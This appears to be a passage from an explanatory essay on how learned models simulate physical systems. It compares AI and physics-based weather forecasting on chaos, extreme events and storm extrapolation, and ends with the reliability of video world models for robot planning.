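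AI judges also make mistakes. The scores from Wu and colleagues ranked models in nearly the same order as human experts did, which supports using them to compare models. But a different AI judge, specialised in physics, passed only 23.6% of real recordings in a test by Tragoudaras and colleagues, compared with 13.9% of generated clips. A third judge, which Khanbayov and Kurban used, gave full marks to a clip that dissolved into noise and the lowest mark to a clean fall.

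Wu and colleagues found that when the prompt spelled out how the scene should change, Sora 2's accuracy rose from 35% to 45%, and the open models gained 10 to 15 percentage points. Similarly, in *Physically Plausible Video Generation via Visual-Semantic Chain-of-Events Conditioning* (2026), describing the chain of events raised Wan 2.2's score on *Physics-IQ* from 38.3 to 44.9. Where a hint corrected the answer, the model could draw the event but had either failed to predict it or misinterpreted the short prompt. Most of Sora 2's answers were still wrong with the hint, and the test can't show whether those errors came from a bad rule of motion, losing track of the scene's state, or poor drawing.

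## How faithful can a simulation be if it skips steps?

A simulated double pendulum can obey the laws of motion and still end up in a different position from the real one. Whether that matters depends on what the simulation is for. The strictest standard of faithfulness is matching the exact trajectory, meaning the pendulum's position at every moment. A looser standard is matching long-run statistics, such as how often the pendulum flips over, regardless of when. A third is just being accurate enough for a decision, such as how far away to stand. A model that skips time steps can do well by one of these standards and badly by another.

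No simulator can match the exact trajectory of a chaotic system for long. By the standard estimate, small errors in the Lorenz system grow exponentially at a rate of about 0.906 per unit of time (the Lyapunov exponent), slightly below the 1.02 that Gonzalez and colleagues measured. A computer that stores numbers to 16 digits starts with an error of around 10⁻¹⁶, which reaches size 1 after ln(10¹⁶)/0.906, or about 41 units of time. By then, two runs with slightly different rounding no longer match from moment to moment. The state of a Lorenz system circles one of two loops and switches between them irregularly. The two runs are often on different loops at the same moment, but over a long enough time both spend about half their time on each.

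The atmosphere behaves similarly. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) ran a physics-based weather model called ICON from five starting states that differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty in a forecast. On ICON's finest grid, with points 2.5 kilometres apart, the typical difference in wind between the runs grew about 300-fold in 12 hours (about 100,000-fold in variance). Growth then slowed, with the uncertainty doubling about once a day. At some point between a few days and two weeks, even this simulator can no longer predict where a particular storm will be.

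### Six hours in one pass

Weather forecasting is the best-tested case of skipping steps, because forecasters can check every prediction against what happened. A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into cells and repeatedly updates the wind, temperature and pressure in each one. ICON, one such model, needs short time steps partly because it simulates sound waves. Sound travels about 12 kilometres in 36 seconds, and the simulation can become unstable if a wave crosses too much of the grid in one step.

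A learned model has no such limit. Its developers take pairs of past atmospheric states, usually 6 to 24 hours apart, and train a network to turn the earlier one into the later one:

x(t + Δt) = NN(x(t)).

To forecast further ahead, the model feeds each output back in as the next input. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF, 2026) says its network, AIFS, forecasts this way in six-hour steps.

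| Model | Type | Time step | Steps in a three-day forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICON, 2.5 km grid | Physics-based | 4.5 s | 57,600 |
| ICON, 20 km grid | Physics-based | 36 s | 7,200 |
| AIFS, GraphCast, Aurora | Network | 6 h | 12 |
| GenCast | Diffusion network | 12 h | 6 |
| Pangu-Weather | Network | 24 h | 3 |

GenCast is the closest of these to an autoregressive video model. It generates each new state from noise, given the previous two states, so each of its six steps takes several denoising passes.

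The savings in computing are large. *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2023) reports that each experiment took 16 core hours with Pangu-Weather, 2,900 with ICON on a 20-kilometre grid and 1.3 million with ICON on a 2.5-kilometre grid.

The forecasts are also good. ECMWF began running an ensemble version of AIFS alongside its physics-based system on 1 July 2025. An ensemble is a set of forecasts, 51 in this case, that shows the range of possible weather. According to ECMWF's newsletter (2025), the AIFS ensemble beat the physics-based one by up to 20% on measures such as surface temperature, although its grid is coarser (31 kilometres instead of 9). ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* reports that it did worse in some tests higher in the atmosphere. ECMWF says version 2 replaced this version on 12 May 2026.

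Independent tests have found similar results. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, scored three-day forecasts of land temperature in 2022 by comparing each ensemble's whole range of predictions with the actual temperature. Google's WeatherNext 2 scored 25% better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, and a version of GenCast scored 17% better. But a routine statistical correction improved the physics-based ensemble's score by 14%, so some of the networks' advantage probably comes from correcting the simulator's regular errors.

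### Why longer steps can be more accurate

A physics engine normally becomes more accurate as its time step gets shorter, but the weather model Pangu-Weather becomes less accurate. It consists of four separate networks, with steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) repeatedly fed each network its own output until its forecasts were no longer useful, judged by how well the predicted departures from normal weather matched the real ones. Forecasts from the 24-hour network stayed useful for 9.3 days, compared with 2.0 days for the 1-hour network.

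If all four networks calculated the atmosphere's motion exactly, four 6-hour steps would give the same result as one 24-hour step:

F₂₄(x) = F₆(F₆(F₆(F₆(x)))).

Pangu's networks, each trained for a different time step, are not consistent with one another. In 2023, Selz and Craig found that the spread of an ensemble jumped whenever the forecast switched networks. Pangu's developers work around this by taking as many 24-hour steps as possible and using the other networks only to fill the gaps. *K2V* takes a similar approach to video with its keyframes. A network trained to jump to a distant state can therefore predict that state best without being a faster version of a step-by-step simulator.

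The 1-hour network probably did poorly partly because it makes 24 times as many passes per day, each of which can add an error. Hassanzadeh and colleagues offer a further explanation, which they tested on the two-scale Lorenz 96 system. This system has 8 slow variables, which represent large weather patterns, and 256 fast ones, which represent small-scale turbulence. They trained one network on only the slow variables at every tenth time step, and another of the same design on all the variables at every step.

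The network with complete data behaved more like the real system, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of the network that never saw the fast variables. In the real system, errors in the fast variables quickly spread to the slow ones. The second network learned only the average effect of the fast variables, and its Lyapunov exponent, which measures how fast small errors grow, was about eight times too small. Coarse-graining improved the forecasts by removing the real system's rapid error growth.

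Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to predict the past. On real weather data, a network made skilful predictions up to 6.5 days back, compared with 9.1 days forwards. A physics-based simulation fails almost at once if run backwards, because friction and mixing smooth out differences, and reversing them makes tiny errors grow rapidly. The researchers ask whether weather networks learn the atmosphere's dynamics or learn the weather "the way one learns a video", which can be played in either direction. They don't conclude that the networks learn only in this second way, partly because the Lorenz network with complete data lost its ability to predict the past. The result shows that a network can forecast well while modelling time as far more reversible than it is.

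### Do small errors grow as they should?

In their 2023 study, Selz and Craig gave Pangu-Weather the same kind of test as ICON, with five starting states that differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty. After three days, the variance of the wind had grown by a factor of only 3.1, which left it about five orders of magnitude below ICON's. If this result were right, better measurements could extend weather forecasts indefinitely. But when the starting states differed by the full usual uncertainty, Pangu's errors grew at roughly the right rate after the first day.

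Their 2026 study covered six learned models, and none of them correctly reproduced how tiny errors grow. Pangu-Weather and Aurora showed no rapid growth. GraphCast came closest to ICON's growth rate, but its errors were spread fairly evenly over the map, whereas ICON's appeared where it was raining. FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, which combines a physics-based simulator with a network, showed rapid growth on a graphics processor but not on an ordinary one. The growth came from numerical noise in the hardware, so a test that measured only how fast errors grew would have overrated these two models.

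This failure matters less for everyday forecasts than it may seem. Selz and Craig estimate that the rapid growth of tiny errors would dominate only if forecasters cut the uncertainty in their starting data to about a tenth of its present level. Until then, a network can fail to reproduce the butterfly effect and still help someone decide whether to cancel a flight. But it would give a scientist the wrong answer about how far ahead anyone could ever forecast.

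Long-run statistics can also look right when the process behind them is wrong. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, measured how much energy winds carry in weather patterns of different sizes. They ran 50 five-day forecasts per model, all from the same date. AIFS, GenCast and FourCastNet 3 had realistic amounts of energy at most scales, but they didn't properly reproduce how energy tends to pass from smaller patterns to larger ones in the real atmosphere. NeuralGCM did, though it had too little energy in medium-sized patterns. Five days is too short to test a model's climate, but the results show that a model can match a statistic without having the right dynamics.

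For longer runs, Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite networks that closely reproduce important climate statistics of the detailed simulations they learned from. They also cite simplified learned models that lacked some of the system's variables and responded wrongly when an outside influence changed. So a model can predict the right averages for the present climate but the wrong ones for a warmer climate, just as a model that correctly predicts how a ball falls on Earth can be wrong about Mars.

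### Storms stronger than any in training

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested extrapolation by controlling a network's training data. They took weather data from 1979 to 2015 and removed every sample with a tropical air pressure below 988 hectopascals. This removed a quarter of the data, including roughly all hurricanes of Category 3 to 5, because stronger storms have lower pressure at their centre. For comparison, they made a second training set by removing a random quarter of the data but keeping the strong storms. They trained five copies of FourCastNet on each set and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

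The networks whose training data included strong storms forecast new ones fairly well, though a little too weak. The networks trained without them predicted pressures that barely fell below 980 hectopascals, while Category 5 storms reach 970 or less. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in training, these networks predicted that it would weaken. They were still as good as the others at forecasting ordinary weather and where the storms would go, so an overall accuracy score would not have revealed the problem.

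The networks did better when the gap in their training data was smaller. When Sun and colleagues removed strong storms from only the North Atlantic or only the western Pacific, the networks could still forecast storms strengthening there, often to pressures below 970 hectopascals. They had evidently transferred something from one ocean to another. Strong storms outside the tropics didn't help in the same way, although their pressures were just as low, because they draw their energy from a different process. The video models that Kang and colleagues trained on balls similarly did better with gaps inside the training range than with speeds beyond it.

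Even the FourCastNet copies trained on all the data broke a physical rule. The inward push of the pressure around a tropical storm should balance the forces from the circling wind and the Earth's rotation, but in the forecasts it didn't within about 200 kilometres of the centre.

Newer networks have improved on some of this, but not all. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared ensemble forecasts of storms in 2025. For about 90% of the 41 storms they could score, FGN, the network behind WeatherNext 2, gave the storm's actual position a higher probability than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble did. But FGN and GenCast both underestimated the strongest winds, while the physics-based ensemble's average error in peak wind stayed below 10%. FGN would therefore be more useful to an official choosing which stretch of coast to evacuate, but an engineer who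 needs to know whether a roof will hold would have reason to prefer the physics-based ensemble.

### The argument over record heat

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (April 2026), Zhang, Fischer and colleagues reported what looked like a general failure of AI weather models to extrapolate. For each place and month, they found the record high temperature, low temperature and wind speed from 1979 to 2017. The weather in 2020 broke the heat records 162,751 times, the cold records 32,991 times and the wind records 53,345 times, counting each grid cell and time separately. GraphCast and FuXi usually beat ECMWF's physics-based forecast across all days, but on the record-breaking cases the physics-based forecast beat them and Pangu-Weather at nearly every lead time. The AI models' errors also grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the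 weather broke the record.

Other researchers objected that the test treated different kinds of forecast as equivalent. Suppose the local record is 40°C and a physics-based model predicts 42 on ten different days. The temperature reaches 42 on five of them and only 38 on the other five. A network trained on squared error learns to predict the average, 40, on all ten days, as with the pendulum that might swing either way. Its mean squared error is half that of the physics-based model. But if we count only the five days that broke the record, the physics-based model is perfect and the network is always two degrees too low.

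Zhang and colleagues knew of this problem, so they also compared the models on cases where the forecast itself exceeded the record, and the physics-based model still did better. But Zhang then co-wrote *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which found that the ranking depends heavily on how forecasts are scored. The physics-based model missed fewer records than the networks but predicted more that never happened. It tended to score better when only actual extremes counted, while the networks generally scored better when false alarms counted too.

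Ensembles avoid much of the difficulty because they can forecast several possible outcomes instead of one average. In Wessel and colleagues' tests, between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. The routine correction that improved the physics-based ensemble's ordinary forecasts also reduced the physics-based ensemble's share to between 9% and 16%, but the networks still gave better probabilities for records overall.

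Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, looked at weather records broken by larger and larger margins. For heat, the advantage of four AI ensembles grew with the margin, but it shrank for forecasts further ahead. For wind, their advantage faded as the margins grew. The researchers also found that the ranking of single forecasts could reverse when they changed which dataset counted as the true weather.

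These results seriously weaken the claim that learned models can't predict anything beyond past records. They don't overturn Sun and colleagues' result, because the two tests involve different kinds of extrapolation. A record July temperature for London may be ordinary for Madrid, and the network's training data includes Madrid. Sun and colleagues removed strong tropical storms from the training data for every region, so their network had no examples from elsewhere to learn from.

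ECMWF builds both physics-based models and neural networks, and it has responded to the criticism by changing how it trains the networks. It says probabilistic training deals with the mismatch between earlier networks' forecast probabilities and reality. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that adding physical constraints substantially improved rain and snow forecasts. ECMWF also says it wants to combine the two approaches, not replace physics-based modelling.

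### From weather to video

Weather forecasting shows that a network can skip thousands of small updates and still predict a chaotic system well enough to be useful. This doesn't show that video models do the same, because weather networks are given the physical quantities they need much more directly. Pangu-Weather receives 69 values, such as wind, temperature and pressure, at each of about a million points around the globe. A video model has to estimate speeds from images, and errors in those estimates may have caused many of the failures with lamps and falling balls.

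Weather networks also depend on a simulator. Their main training data, ERA5, comes from a physics-based model that ECMWF continually corrected with observations, and most of their forecasts start from a state that a similar system prepared. The networks therefore learn from the results of small steps that a simulator has already run. Ordinary video footage doesn't include a record of the underlying state.

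Accurate forecasts also don't show what happens inside a single pass through the network. A network that predicts 24 hours ahead might make a series of coarse updates from layer to layer, or it might go straight to the answer. The tests of error growth rule out a faithful copy of the fast, small-scale motion, but not either of these possibilities. Some evidence suggests that weather networks don't simply copy their training data. Sun and colleagues cite work in which these networks predicted how the atmosphere would respond to local disturbances unlike any pattern in that data. To learn how a video model reaches its answer, researchers would still have to alter that model's internal states.

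### When a robot relies on the video

In robotics, video models need to be accurate enough to base decisions on. Mei, Yin and colleagues (2026) survey four main uses in *Robotic Video World Models*. A video model can generate training examples for a robot, act as a practice environment, test a policy (the program that chooses the robot's actions) or help the robot plan by predicting the result of each possible action. Video models are most attractive for things like cloth, which physics engines struggle to simulate. But Mei and colleagues warn that they still make objects appear, vanish or deform in impossible ways.

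How much such errors matter depends on what the model is used for. Suppose a video model shows every real success correctly but turns 2% of failures into successes, perhaps because a dropped cup jumps back into the gripper. If one policy really succeeds 80% of the time and another 60%, their simulated success rates will be about 80.4% and 60.8%, which is easily accurate enough to choose between them.

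Now suppose a robot uses the same model to choose among 100 plans, only one of which works. The model shows that plan succeeding, along with about two of the 99 bad ones. If the robot picks at random from the plans that appear to succeed, its chance of picking the one that works is only about one in three. Searching through more bad plans lowers that chance, because the model may wrongly show any of them succeeding.

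Comparing policies can also fail if the video model's errors favour one of them. A policy that pushes cups could look better than one that lifts them just because the model gets friction wrong. A robot can limit the damage from a bad prediction by carrying out only the first part of a plan, then looking at the real scene and planning again, much as forecasters restart their models from new observations. This helps when a small error would have grown over time, but not when the first push knocks the cup off the table. A policy trained inside the model may also learn actions that work only because of the model's mistakes, since training reinforces whatever succeeds there.
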